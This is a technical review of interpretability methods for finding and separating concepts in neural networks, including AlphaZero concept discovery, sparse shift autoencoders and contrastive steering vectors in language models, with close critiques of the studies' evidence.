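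Schut and colleagues chose the layers by comparing positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from grandmasters' games. In layer 19, the activations spanned 8,269 dimensions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. In layer 23, which is in the part of the network that selects moves, the numbers were 6,771 and 6,544. The inputs spanned almost the same number of dimensions, 728 for AlphaZero and 730 for humans, so the additional dimensions probably came from the network's processing and not from a greater variety of positions. Schut and colleagues call the number of dimensions, or rank, an informal proxy for the number of concepts. If the layer uses superposition, rank can't give an exact count, because the layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions.

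### Filtering the candidates

The search produced many vectors that described familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To find useful ones, Schut and colleagues collected prototypes for each vector. A prototype is a further position where AlphaZero's chosen line scores at least as high on the vector as an inferior line at every depth. The researchers then used the prototypes to teach an earlier version of AlphaZero, the student.

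The student was the latest training checkpoint that agreed with the finished AlphaZero on the best move in fewer than 20% of the positions. The researchers report that this requirement removed 97.6% of the candidates. They trained the student to match AlphaZero's move probabilities on some prototypes and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

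Students learned faster from prototypes than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training iterations of self-play. But they also improved more on random positions than students taught with random positions did, so part of the benefit may come from prototypes being instructive in general. The comparison also doesn't show whether a vector represents a single concept or a recurring combination. If a vector mixes space and recapture, its prototypes may often involve both, and a student can still learn to play such positions better.

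The second filter tests whether a concept is new. Schut and colleagues took directions that summarise the activations from human games and did the same for AlphaZero's games. They tried to rebuild each concept vector from k directions of either kind:

novelty = error with k human directions − error with k AlphaZero directions

The error is the squared length of the part of the vector that the directions can't reproduce. The researchers kept a vector only if its novelty was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the vectors that had passed the first filter. Of every 1,000 initial vectors, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

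A mixed vector can pass this filter as easily as a pure one. Suppose f and n are perpendicular unit vectors, where f is a familiar concept that both the human and AlphaZero directions can represent, and n is a new concept that only the AlphaZero directions can represent. The pure vector n has an error of 1 with the human directions and 0 with AlphaZero's, so its novelty is 1. The mixture n + f has the same errors and the same novelty, as does n plus any other multiple of f.

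### Teaching grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human study. Each solved puzzles based on prototypes from three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Schut and colleagues divided the puzzles at random between the first and last rounds and didn't tell the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

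| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2.

The PNAS article gives the average improvement as 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. The players solved 11 more puzzles in total. If their scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts and fell on 2, each by a whole number of puzzles, the standard error across concepts can't be below about 0.3. At best, the average would then be more than two and a half standard errors above zero. That is still evidence of improvement, but it is weaker than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

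Schut and colleagues describe no control group. The players may have learned the individual concepts, or just to look for the kind of counterintuitive move that AlphaZero tends to play. Schut and colleagues raise this second possibility, but think players of this level are less susceptible to it because they already look for non-obvious ideas. A group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions would have helped to distinguish the two explanations. The researchers present the study as a proof of concept, which seems right with four participants and about four puzzles per concept in each round.

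### One concept or several?

Schut and colleagues describe one discovered concept in detail. In one puzzle, White moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance. The advance weakens the black king, which makes a later queen sacrifice work. In another, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice near White's own king. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles in the first round and two of the four in the last.

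They summarise the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, often to place pieces better. They admit that it isn't immediately clear what the puzzles have in common. AlphaZero may have a single idea for which chess players have no word, as in the earlier example of entropy, but a vector that mixed several ordinary ideas would produce a similar description.

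To understand such concepts better, they fitted a graph with edges between discovered concepts and known ones. Each edge's weight depends on how strongly the two concepts are related and how often they occur together. The concept from the puzzles has a positive edge to "space", which they explain by the plan's tendency to gain space. It has a negative edge from "space", perhaps because a player with little space has more to gain. It also has positive edges to and from "recapture", possibly because the plan wins material back later.

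These explanations are plausible, but a vector that combined space and recapture would also be related to both and occur with both. In the preprint's graph, a concept is linked to 29% of the others on average. This density doesn't prove that the vectors are mixed, because chess concepts really are connected. But it does mean that the links can't serve as evidence that each vector carries one concept.

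The PNAS article also acknowledges that a plan may contain several concepts, although the method looks for a single one to explain it. This weakens the argument for adding inferior lines. If a plan first gains space and then recaptures a piece, comparisons at different depths may need both concepts, as in the example above, and the vector that satisfies them all will be a mixture of the two.

Neither the preprint nor the main PNAS article reports an experiment that varies the number of inferior lines and measures how polysemantic the resulting vectors are. For plans with one main idea, it is reasonable to hypothesize that more lines make polysemantic vectors less likely, but Schut and colleagues' results don't test this. They have better evidence that the whole procedure, including two severe filters, can select positions from which another network, and perhaps a grandmaster, can learn.

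### Contrastive sparse autoencoders

*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) applied the same kind of comparison to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Poupart trained a dictionary of 2,048 entries on many pairs of lines instead of solving for one vector per plan. Each input joined the activations for a starting position and a later position, from either a good line or an inferior one.

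He divided the dictionary into shared entries, intended for what the two lines have in common, and differentiating entries, intended for what distinguishes them. If c⁺ and c⁻ are the strengths of a shared entry in the good and the inferior line, and d⁺ and d⁻ those of a differentiating entry, the training objective adds the penalty

sum of |c⁺ − c⁻| over shared entries + sum of |d⁺ × d⁻| over differentiating entries

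The first term is zero if every shared entry is equally strong in both lines, and the second is zero if no differentiating entry is active in both. A concept that is active in both lines but stronger in one fits neither group. If its strengths are 2 and 1, it adds 1 to the penalty as a shared entry or 2 as a differentiating one. Contrastive constraints handle this case more naturally because they only require the first score to be higher.

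The separation was weak. Poupart trained linear classifiers to tell good lines from inferior ones and measured them by the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected. Random guessing would score about 0.5 on equal numbers of both. Classifiers using the differentiating entries scored 0.566, and those using the shared entries, which ideally carry no information about the difference, scored 0.537. Classifiers using all the entries scored 0.578.

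Some entries were also not concepts in any useful sense. One responded mainly to the square in the lower left corner of the board, and another to positions from a single line of play. Poupart also found entries that seemed to represent the protection of pieces and threats by rooks, but he selected these examples by hand.

Unlike a vector fitted to one plan, a dictionary trained on many pairs could find concepts that recur across plans. But Poupart, too, leaves open how the choice of inferior lines affects the result, including how much of their path they should share with the good line. Schut and colleagues varied this amount of overlap when they added branches at different depths.

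### Sparse vectors in later chess networks

Learned dictionaries remain popular in work on chess. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) decomposes the activations of a newer Leela network into sparse entries. *Chessformer* (2026) interprets Maia-3 with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that also predicts one layer's activations from another's. These methods can supply candidate concepts, but they don't learn their entries by requiring a chosen line to rank above an inferior one.

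*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, by Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), is a closer follow-up. They fitted vectors with an L1 penalty to a 270-million-parameter network that plays at grandmaster level without search. The positions they used illustrated six human concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts, which are protected squares where a knight is hard to drive away. They then tested the vectors on 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. Experts had labelled these positions for the test, 40 for each concept.

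The sparse vectors were 77 to 86% accurate on standard chess and 71 to 77% on Chess960. They did better than logistic regression, a common way to fit a linear classifier, on all six concepts in both tests. This is encouraging for the L1 norm, though vectors can transfer better for reasons other than being purer.

We would expect this loss of accuracy if the vectors partly rely on confounding concepts. In standard chess, a knight outpost tends to occur with certain pawn structures, which a vector can use as additional evidence. If the shuffled starting positions make those structures less common, this evidence is available less often. The accuracy for knight outposts fell from 84 to 72%, one of the two largest drops. Lomasov and colleagues instead attribute the decline to the network, which they think relies more on memorised patterns than on abstract concepts. Training on Chess960 positions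 should help to separate the explanations, since the resulting vectors may no longer rely on confounding concepts that only work in standard chess. Accuracy remained low when they did this, at 66 to 76%, which favours their view. But they had few Chess960 positions to train on, which could also have kept the accuracy down.

Lomasov and colleagues also found that accuracy fell with depth, from about 80–85% in the early layers to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. Schut and colleagues chose late layers because they expected more complex concepts there. If human concepts become harder to read linearly there, vectors from late layers will be harder to check against known concepts, the only ones with labels. However, AlphaZero's strategic themes scored 0.92 in a late layer, so the decline may be specific to networks that play without a search, or may arise because Lomasov and colleagues read the activations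 at the model's chosen move.

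## Separating concepts when each pair differs in several of them

A chess plan may both gain space and win material, and a vector fitted to that plan alone may mix the two concepts. Other plans do only one of these. A method that analyses many pairs together can use this variation to separate the concepts, even if every pair also differs in something else.

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for separating concepts in language models when each pair differs in several of them, and proves that it works under certain conditions. The method doesn't need labels for the concepts that differ in each pair, or a list of possible concepts.

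### The sparse shift autoencoder

Joshi and colleagues illustrate the idea with two descriptions, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". Each involves five concepts: a judgement of looks, a colour, a shape, a texture and an object. Only looks, colour and texture change, so the shape and the object cancel in the difference vector:

Δ = (change in looks) × d_looks + (change in colour) × d_colour + (change in texture) × d_texture

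We can't tell from this pair alone which part of Δ belongs to which concept. But if another pair differs in colour and texture but not looks, and a third differs in looks and colour but not texture, then each of the three concepts varies in a different set of pairs.

A sparse shift autoencoder looks for these patterns. Its encoder turns each difference vector into a code h, a list with one entry per candidate concept, and its decoder rebuilds the difference vector from the code:

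h = E·Δ + e
rebuilt Δ = D·h + b

E and D are matrices and e and b are constant vectors, so both steps are affine. The encoder has no ReLU, so entries can be negative, which lets the same entry represent both a change from pink to grey and the reverse.

Training minimises the average squared difference between Δ and its rebuilt version, while keeping the average number of non-zero entries in h at or below a cap, β. Gradient-based training can't handle this number because it changes in jumps, so Joshi and colleagues cap the L1 norm of h instead. They also rescale every column of D to length 1 after each training step. Otherwise the network could get around the cap by halving every entry of h and doubling every column of D, which would leave the rebuilt vector unchanged.

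Each column of D is what one entry contributes to the activations. If an entry represents colour alone, its column is the direction the network uses to encode colour, and researchers can add it to activations as a steering vector. They can find out what an unlabelled column represents by steering with it and reading the output.

### What reconstruction alone can recover

The theorem has two stages, and it supposes that the code has exactly as many entries as there are concepts that change within pairs. The first stage ignores the cap and needs three assumptions:

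- The network encodes concepts linearly.
- The directions of the concepts that change within pairs are linearly independent, so none is a combination of the others.
- The changes are varied enough to span all these concepts. This fails if, for example, formality always changes by exactly half as much as French.

Under these assumptions, any autoencoder that minimises the reconstruction error recovers the concepts up to an invertible mixing. The true directions would reconstruct every difference vector perfectly, so every optimal decoder must too. Its columns must therefore span the same space as the concept directions, but many other sets of columns also span that space.

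For French and formality, the columns could be d₁ + d₂ and d₂ instead of d₁ and d₂. A pair in which French rises by 2 and formality by 1 has

Δ = 2 × d₁ + 1 × d₂ = 2 × (d₁ + d₂) − 1 × d₂,

so the code (2, −1) rebuilds it as accurately as the true changes, (2, 1). Steering with the first column would raise French and formality equally.

The independence assumption covers only the concepts that change within pairs. Once the two-neuron layer from earlier also encodes humour, no reading vector can isolate French. But if both texts in every pair are equally funny, humour cancels and the assumption holds for French and formality, so the decoder can recover both writing directions. The encoder separates these concepts only in differences between paired texts. Applied to a single text, it would still subtract 0.75 from the French score for each unit of humour. The theorem therefore guarantees good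 steering vectors, but not good detectors for individual texts.

Joshi and colleagues suggest forming pairs by drawing any two prompts from a dataset. This is easy, but it may violate the independence assumption. Two random texts from a broad collection may differ in almost anything, so nearly every concept the layer encodes will change in some pair. If the layer uses superposition, these concepts outnumber its dimensions, so their directions can't all be independent. Pairs that differ in only a few concepts are less likely to cause this problem.

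### How the cap removes the mixing

The second stage sets β to the true average number of concepts that change in a pair. Suppose a third of the pairs change only French, a third change only formality and a third change both. Let a be the change in French and f the change in formality.

| Concepts that change | Code with columns d₁ and d₂ | Code with columns d₁ + d₂ and d₂ |
|---|---|---|
| French | (a, 0) | (a, −a) |
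| Formality | (0, f) | (0, f) |
| Both | (a, f) | (a, f − a) |

The true columns have 1, 1 and 2 non-zero entries, an average of 4/3. The mixed columns have 2, 1 and 2, an average of 5/3, which exceeds the cap.

The general proof uses an argument by Lachapelle and colleagues (2023). Each entry of a mixed code is a weighted sum of changes in concepts, so it is non-zero whenever any of those concepts changes, unless the changes happen to cancel. Because the mixing is invertible, we can match each entry to a different concept that it contains. Each entry is then non-zero at least as often as its matched concept changes. The cap rules out any entry being non-zero more often than that, so the entry matched to French can include formality only if formality never changes unless French changes too.

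The fourth assumption rules out this remaining possibility by requiring that, for any two concepts, some pairs change the first but not the second, and others change the second but not the first. No pair has to change only one concept. Suppose every pair changes exactly two of French, formality and humour, and all three combinations are equally common. With the true columns, every pair needs two entries. If the French column also contains formality, pairs that change French and humour need three entries, and the average rises to 7/3. This exceeds the cap, so the theorem isolates all three concepts even though no pair changes only one of them.

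If French and formality change together in every pair, the theorem fails because the true columns use two entries for each pair, and any other two columns that span the same space use at most two. For example, d₁ + d₂ and d₁ − d₂ also satisfy the cap. More pairs of this kind don't rule out these other columns, however much the sizes of the two changes vary.

If French sometimes changes alone but formality never does, the French column d₁ will contain only French, while the formality column can contain any amount of French. For example, replacing the formality column d₂ with d₂ + 5 × d₁ doesn't change the number of entries used.

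### Exact changes and the L1 norm

The fourth assumption also requires the sizes of the changes to vary continuously, so that they almost never cancel exactly. This excludes concepts that are either present or absent. Suppose every change in the table has size 1, and French and formality rise together when both change. The mixed code for these pairs is then (1, 0), with one non-zero entry instead of two. The mixed columns now average 4/3 non-zero entries, the same as the true ones, so the cap can't rule them out.

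One of the datasets Joshi and colleagues built may have this problem. It consists of pairs of single words that differ in gender, in language (English or French), or in both, in equal numbers. In all four printed examples where both differ, the French word is masculine and the English word is feminine, as in "Taureau" and "Cow". If the whole dataset follows this pattern and each concept has only two values, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the two concepts will separate.

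Replacing the count with the L1 norm in training introduces another gap between theory and practice. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1, and every change has size 1. With the true columns, the code has an L1 norm of 1 when one concept changes and 2 when both do. With columns halfway between the two directions, at 45° to each, the norm is always √2, about 1.41. The mixed columns therefore have the lower average when more than about 41% of pairs change both concepts. In the gender and language dataset only a third of pairs do, so the true columns would still have the lower average if the directions were perpendicular. But pairs of ordinary texts probably change many concepts at once, and for those a cap on the L1 norm is less reliable than a cap on the count.

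### The mean correlation coefficient

Joshi and colleagues use the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) to measure how well a code recovers known concepts. They compute the absolute correlation between each entry of the code and each concept across the test examples, then match entries to concepts one to one so that the sum of the correlations is as high as possible. The MCC is the average correlation over the matched pairs. It equals 1 if every concept correlates perfectly with its own entry, whatever the order and scale of the entries.

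For example, suppose entry 1 has a correlation of 0.9 with French and 0.5 with formality, and entry 2 has 0.8 with French and 0.3 with formality. Matching entry 1 to French and entry 2 to formality gives 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2, and the reverse gives 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3. The second matching has the higher total, so the MCC is 1.3 / 2 = 0.65.

The MCC can be high even when entries mix concepts considerably. If French and formality vary independently and by the same amount, an entry that measures French plus half of formality has a correlation of 0.89 with French. If a second entry measures formality plus half of French, the MCC of the two entries is also 0.89.

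MCC is similarly lenient in Joshi and colleagues' synthetic tests. They generated changes in known concepts, following the theorem's assumptions, and mixed them with a random linear map. With three concepts and up to two changing at once, the sparse shift autoencoder reached an MCC of 0.999. An affine autoencoder without the cap reached 0.873, even though the theory allows it to mix the concepts freely. With ten concepts and up to seven changing at once, the scores were 0.993 and 0.769. These results strongly support the second stage of the theorem, and they show that a model can score in the 0.80s while still mixing concepts.

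### Results on Gemma and Pythia

For the main tests, Joshi and colleagues used final-layer activations from Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters. They compared their method with GemmaScope, a collection of ordinary sparse autoencoders trained on a broad range of text, and with linear probes, which are classifiers trained on the concept labels.

| Dataset | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Linear probe |
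|---|---|---|---|
| Language (words) | 0.912 | 0.861 | 0.879 |
| Gender (words) | 0.902 | 0.854 | 0.868 |
| Gender and language (words) | 0.890 | 0.839 | 0.856 |
| Correlated languages (words) | 0.905 | 0.576 | 0.775 |
| Truthfulness | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.776 |
| Sycophancy | 0.707 | 0.634 | 1.000 |
| Refusal | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.900 |
| Gender in biographies | 0.823 | 0.739 | 0.973 |

The sparse shift autoencoder scored highest on all four sets of word pairs, without using labels. The probe did better on the four sets of longer texts and had a perfect score on sycophancy. Labels are therefore probably worth using when they already exist for a concept.

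The largest advantage was on the correlated languages dataset, where some pairs switch between English and French and others between English and German. The two concepts are related because both involve English, but each pair changes only one of them, so this dataset doesn't test whether the method can separate concepts that change together. The gender and language dataset does test this, and there the advantage over GemmaScope was only 0.05. The datasets where only one concept varies can't test separation at all.

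The advantage on correlated languages was also much smaller in Pythia-70M (70 million parameters). The sparse shift autoencoder scored 0.709 there, compared with 0.697 for an existing sparse autoencoder trained on broad text. The sparse autoencoders that Joshi and colleagues trained on the same word pairs scored only 0.52 to 0.55. On sycophancy, the sparse shift autoencoder scored 0.430, lower than the existing autoencoder's 0.493.

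### Steering and transfer

To test steering, Joshi and colleagues held out pairs that differ in one concept and measured the cosine similarity between a decoder column and the true difference vector. Methods with a higher MCC generally produced more accurate steering vectors, especially on the two datasets with two varying concepts.

They also tested whether the vectors transfer by learning an English-to-French vector from words for occupations and applying it to words for household objects. The sparse shift vectors moved the activations closer to the French ones than the other methods' vectors did, while vectors from ordinary sparse autoencoders did no better than simple baselines. This is evidence against confounding, since a vector that partly represented occupations should have worked less well on household objects. But the test would not have detected a confounding concept that accompanies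 French in both vocabularies.

In a third test, they had the model continue prompts such as "The CEO of the tech startup announced" while adding the decoder column most correlated with gender. Female pronouns became dominant at a lower steering strength than with GemmaScope. The score counted only gendered words, so it couldn't detect other changes. Some of the printed outputs are ungrammatical, such as one in which a physicist works late "to her latest scientific breakthrough", which suggests that adding the vector sometimes produced a pronoun at the expense of grammar.

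### Larger encoders

Nobody knows how many concepts vary in a collection of real texts, so a researcher can't give the code the exact size the theorem requires. Joshi and colleagues compared codes of the correct size with larger ones. With the larger codes, the MCC fell from 0.99 to between 0.70 and 0.76 on the word datasets, and from 0.93 to 0.69 on truthfulness. Yet the larger codes gave more accurate steering vectors on every dataset.

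This conflicts with their expectation that better identifiability scores go with better steering. They can't tell whether the concepts became more mixed. The larger code may instead split a concept. For example, one entry might respond to French words for people and another to French words for objects. Each would then correlate only moderately with French overall, which lowers the MCC, but both columns could point in nearly the right direction. If so, the MCC penalises a split that does little harm to steering. The result also means that choosing the code size by MCC may produce worse steering vectors.

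### Tests with four known concepts

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested sparse shift autoencoders, which two of them had worked on originally, alongside other methods. They generated about 380,000 sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and domain, and controlled how often particular values, such as positive sentiment and the science domain, occurred together.

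As the team had predicted from the theory, the sparse shift autoencoder's MCC stayed level as the correlation between two concepts rose to 1. The probes' scores fell once the correlation passed 0.5, but they stayed above the autoencoder's until it reached about 0.9. All the autoencoders tended to spread each concept over many entries, which fits the idea that larger codes split concepts.

Steering was less selective than these scores suggested. Mueller and colleagues steered each concept with the entry most correlated with it and measured the effects with classifiers on the final layer. They then divided the effect on the target concept by the sum of the effects on all unrelated concepts. This ratio averaged between 0.29 and 0.50 for sparse shift autoencoders, so the unintended effects usually added up to more than the intended one. A common type of ordinary sparse autoencoder, which keeps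 a fixed number of entries active, had a higher average in all four comparisons.

If the theorem's assumptions held exactly, adding a decoder column would give the activations of a text that differs in only one concept. The results show that this guarantee did not carry over to this setting. One possible reason is the strength of the intervention. Mueller and colleagues set each entry to five times its highest value in training, and the linear description of the activations may no longer hold that far from real text.

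### Splitting a difference in means

The same approach can break up a vector that researchers already use. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (*Disentangling Steering Vectors*, 2026) started from the difference in mean activations between medical answers and answers to general instructions. They matched each token's activation in the medical answers with the most similar activation from the general ones, so that shared content would cancel when they subtracted one from the other. Then they trained a sparse autoencoder on the difference vectors, using only 16 entries, of which about 4 were active at a time.

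Their decoder has no constant vector b. This matters for one-sided pairs like these, where the first text is always medical and the second never is. If the medical texts always differed from the others by the same amount along one direction, b could store that direction and the code wouldn't need an entry for it. Joshi and colleagues' autoencoder includes b, although their proof treats the encoder and decoder as purely linear.

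In one layer of the language model Qwen2.5-7B, the original vector made answers to unrelated questions bring in mouse models, immune signalling, scientific studies and several other subjects. The autoencoder produced four usable vectors, for cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and disease. To measure how consistent a vector's effect was, Hiramatsu and colleagues asked a language model to name the most prominent concept that steering added to each of 128 answers, then computed the average similarity between the names. This similarity was 0.205 for the original vector and averaged 0.329 across the four new ones.

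The new vectors were more consistent on average in seven of the eight combinations of dataset, model and layer. However, language models had first selected vectors whose effects matched their descriptions, which favours consistent ones. Hiramatsu and colleagues applied the same selection to randomly chosen difference vectors and found that the selection accounted for part of the improvement. The autoencoder still did better in most settings.

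### Learning from filtered datasets

Whole datasets, as well as pairs, can supply the variety that the theorem needs. In *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning* (2024), Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues use what they call concept-conditional datasets, each filtered by one or more concepts, and ask how many are necessary. One dataset might contain images of all kinds, another mostly dark red objects, and a third mostly small ones.

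Each input comes from a hidden representation Z through an unknown function, which can be highly non-linear but must be differentiable and must never map two representations to the same input. A concept is a vector a, and a·Z is its value. The filter keeps inputs whose value appears close to some target t, with normally distributed error of variance σ². At any Z, the density of the filtered data relative to the unfiltered data then satisfies

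log ratio = constant − (a·Z − t)² / 2σ²

The distribution of the unfiltered data cancels in the log ratio of the two datasets' densities, so it can take any form. A classifier trained to tell the two datasets apart estimates this log ratio.

One filter reveals only a squared distance from t. If we filter by the same concept with two targets, t₁ and t₂, and subtract the second log ratio from the first, the squares cancel:

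difference = (t₁ − t₂)(a·Z) / σ² + constant

This gives the concept's value, up to scale and a constant shift. It requires two filtered datasets with different targets and one unfiltered dataset.

Rajendran and colleagues prove that n concepts generally require n + 2 datasets, of which n + 1 are filtered. The number doesn't depend on the dimension of Z. Five concepts in a space of 1,000 dimensions need 7 datasets, whereas methods that aim to recover every dimension typically need interventions on all 1,000. The theorem assumes that each dataset contains enough examples to determine its distribution exactly.

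The concept vectors must be linearly independent, and the filters must combine the concepts in sufficiently different ways. In particular, for any two concepts, one dataset must be filtered by the first but not the second, and another by the second but not the first. If every dataset filtered for red objects is also filtered for large ones, and vice versa, no method can tell red from large. Joshi and colleagues place the same condition on the changes within pairs. The researcher doesn't have to tell the algorithm which concepts each dataset was filtered by, but someone must be able to do the filtering.

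In synthetic tests with two to four concepts in three to eight dimensions, a contrastive algorithm based on the log ratio reached MCCs between 0.86 and 0.98. The algorithm recovers a way to detect each concept but not a direction for changing it, because the filters don't constrain how the rest of the representation changes when a concept does. Sparse shifts are therefore more direct for steering, while filtered datasets suit a researcher who wants detectors and can sort examples by concept.

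### Using the model's own behaviour

A third approach uses variation in the model's behavior. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts* (2025), Goyal, Daumé and colleagues give the example of a language model that reads short biographies and predicts whether each person earns a six-figure salary. It usually answers yes for high-income occupations and no for low-income ones. For medium-income occupations, it answers yes more often for men than for women. Its answers therefore form four groups: high income, medium-income men, medium-income women and low income.

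The two medium-income groups differ in gender, while changing a person's occupation can move them from the high-income group to one of the others. Goyal and colleagues call a concept causally differentiating for two groups if changing it alone moves some examples from the first group to the second, and changing any other single concept never does. They assume that every concept of interest is causally differentiating for at least one pair of groups, and that the logarithm of each group's probability is a linear function of the concepts, apart from a term shared by all groups.

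Goyal and colleagues' method compresses the activations into a short code, with one entry per concept, and trains it on two objectives. The first is to predict the behaviour group from the code with a linear classifier. If there are more groups than concepts, this recovers the concepts up to an affine mixing, much as reconstruction does for sparse shifts. The second is to find examples in two different groups whose codes differ in only one entry. They prove that this removes the mixing under their assumptions. Unlike Joshi and colleagues, they require examples that differ in a single concept, but the algorithm finds them itself, so nobody has to write matched pairs.

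The researchers tested the income example on 20,000 real biographies. They took the activations from real language models but simulated the yes and no answers so that they would know which concepts mattered. For Llama-3.1-8B, the MCC was 0.81 with both objectives and 0.54 for a baseline that kept the prediction objective but replaced the second one with reconstruction of the input. The two entries of an existing sparse autoencoder that best predicted the behaviour scored 0.51. For Qwen-7B, the advantage over the same baseline was smaller, at 0.79 against 0.69.

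The behaviour also determines how detailed the concepts are. Occupation affects the model's judgement only through three income bands, so the method looks for those bands rather than individual professions. This is convenient for explaining a particular decision, but the groups don't reflect concepts that don't affect that decision.

The comparison with sparse autoencoders somewhat favours the new method, which was given the correct number of concepts. The researchers also chose its settings by how well they separated the known concepts on validation data, which requires labels that nobody would have in a real application.

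Goyal and colleagues also applied the method to refusals, where the true concepts are unknown. They sorted prompts into three groups by how likely Llama-3.1-8B was to refuse them, and trained a code with two entries. Harmful prompts, harmless prompts, and harmless prompts that sound harmful formed separate clusters along the two axes, which the researchers interpret as harmfulness and topic. The clusters are informative because training did not use these three labels. Their alignment with the axes is weaker evidence, since the second objective rewards differences along a single axis whether or not the model's refusals depend on two separate concepts.

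## Removing unwanted concepts from contrastive vectors in language models

Separating several concepts at once takes a large collection of pairs in which each concept sometimes changes without the others. A researcher who wants a vector for a single concept, such as "French" or "calm", often lacks such a collection and starts with a difference in means or the weights of a linear classifier. To remove unwanted concepts from this vector, the researcher can change the examples used to compute it, adjust the vector directly, or use a learned dictionary to amplify or split its parts.

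### Matching the examples

A confounding concept cancels out of the difference in means if the two members of every pair express it equally. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) automates this matching for word meanings. To steer a language model from "treasury" to "bank", it uses prompts modelled on a guessing game. One prompt asks the model to guess a word from the clues "money", "finance", "teller" and "account", and the other gives the clues "money", "finance", "bonds" and "reserve". Both prompts are about finance, so that concept should cancel out of the difference vector.

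A language model writes 500 pairs of clue lists for each pair of words, and about 130 remain after filtering. The filters remove lists that give away the answer and pairs whose lists differ in length by more than two tokens. The length filter is needed because if the positive prompts were always longer, the vector would also represent length.

The researchers tested the vectors by using them to steer how Llama-3.1-8B completed unfinished sentences. A judge model scored the shift towards the target word from 0 to 2. The average was 1.28 for sentences that already called for the target, 0.66 for those that called for the source word, and 0.18 for unrelated sentences. Vectors made by subtracting the model's input representations of the two words scored only 0.43 on sentences that already called for the target, and they disrupted unrelated text more. This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit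 of matching, because the weaker vectors also came from a different part of the model.

Matching works even for shared concepts that nobody has thought of, but it can't remove a concept that always accompanies the target.

Counterexamples, in which the target rises and the confounding concept falls, are less efficient for a difference in means than for contrastive constraints. Suppose French rises by 1 in every pair, while formality falls by 1 in a fraction q of pairs and rises by 1 in the rest. The difference in means is then

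v = d₁ + (1 − 2q)d₂

When 10% of the pairs are counterexamples, the weight on formality is still 0.8, and it reaches zero only when half of them are. Used as a constraint, a single counterexample rules out every vector that responds more to formality than to French. Either way, someone has to know that formality is the unwanted concept before writing the counterexamples.

### Choosing the opposite

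Negative examples also determine what the vector means. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) therefore define each vector by a concept and a named antagonist, such as "honesty" and "deception". A language model uses a short description of the contrast to write a shared setup and then two stories based on it, one for each side. The vector is the difference between the average activations on the two sets of stories. The researchers did this for 1,036 pairs of concepts, using about two million stories in five languages and ten genres, which cost about $500 to generate.

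Another method contrasts each concept with the average of many others. Scherbakov and colleagues argue that a vector for "calm" made this way would mostly represent pleasant versus unpleasant emotion, because most of the other emotions are unpleasant. To check this argument with made-up values, suppose calm has a pleasantness of 1 and an arousal of −1.

| Contrast for calm | Its pleasantness | Its arousal | Pleasantness in the vector | Arousal in the vector |
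|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of other emotions | −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Anxious | −1 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Excited | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

Using "anxious" as the opposite of "calm" makes pleasantness less dominant in the vector but doesn't remove it. Only "excited", which is as pleasant as calm, gives a vector for arousal alone. Scherbakov and colleagues could reply that the pair defines the concept, so a calm–anxious vector should contain everything that distinguishes calm from anxious. The label would then be accurate, but a user who wanted only arousal would still have the wrong vector.

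Averaging several contrasts can also help. A vector from "treasury" to "bank" subtracts "treasury" at full weight, including its connection to government. Averaging the vectors from five source words to "bank" keeps "bank" at full weight but gives anything peculiar to one source a weight of only −1/5. Wang and colleagues found that such averages also steered the model away from related words they hadn't used to build the averages. But averaging doesn't dilute what the source words have in common, so if most of the contrasting emotions are unpleasant, the average can still subtract much of that unpleasantness.

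Scherbakov and colleagues measured how the vectors depended on the stories used to build them. They used the AUROC, which here is the probability that a random story about the concept scores higher than a random story about its antagonist. Vectors built from eight stories about the concept and eight about its antagonist had a median AUROC between 0.81 and 0.93 across three models. But two vectors built from different sets of eight stories had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47, so quite different vectors ranked the stories well. With 500 stories on each side, the similarity rose to at least 0.994.

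A stable vector can still contain a confounding concept. Vectors built from one generator's stories classified the other generator's stories almost perfectly, with a median AUROC of at least 0.993. But the two generators' vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.87, which is far too low for sampling noise to explain. If each vector is the sum of a shared part and a generator-specific part, with all parts perpendicular and the two specific parts equally long, then each specific part is nearly 40% as long as the shared one. Changing the prompt format also shifted the vectors, more for verbosity and reasoning style than for violence or comfort. These tests show that the concepts are detectable across many kinds of story, but they all used the same antagonists, so they don't measure how much the choice of antagonist matters.

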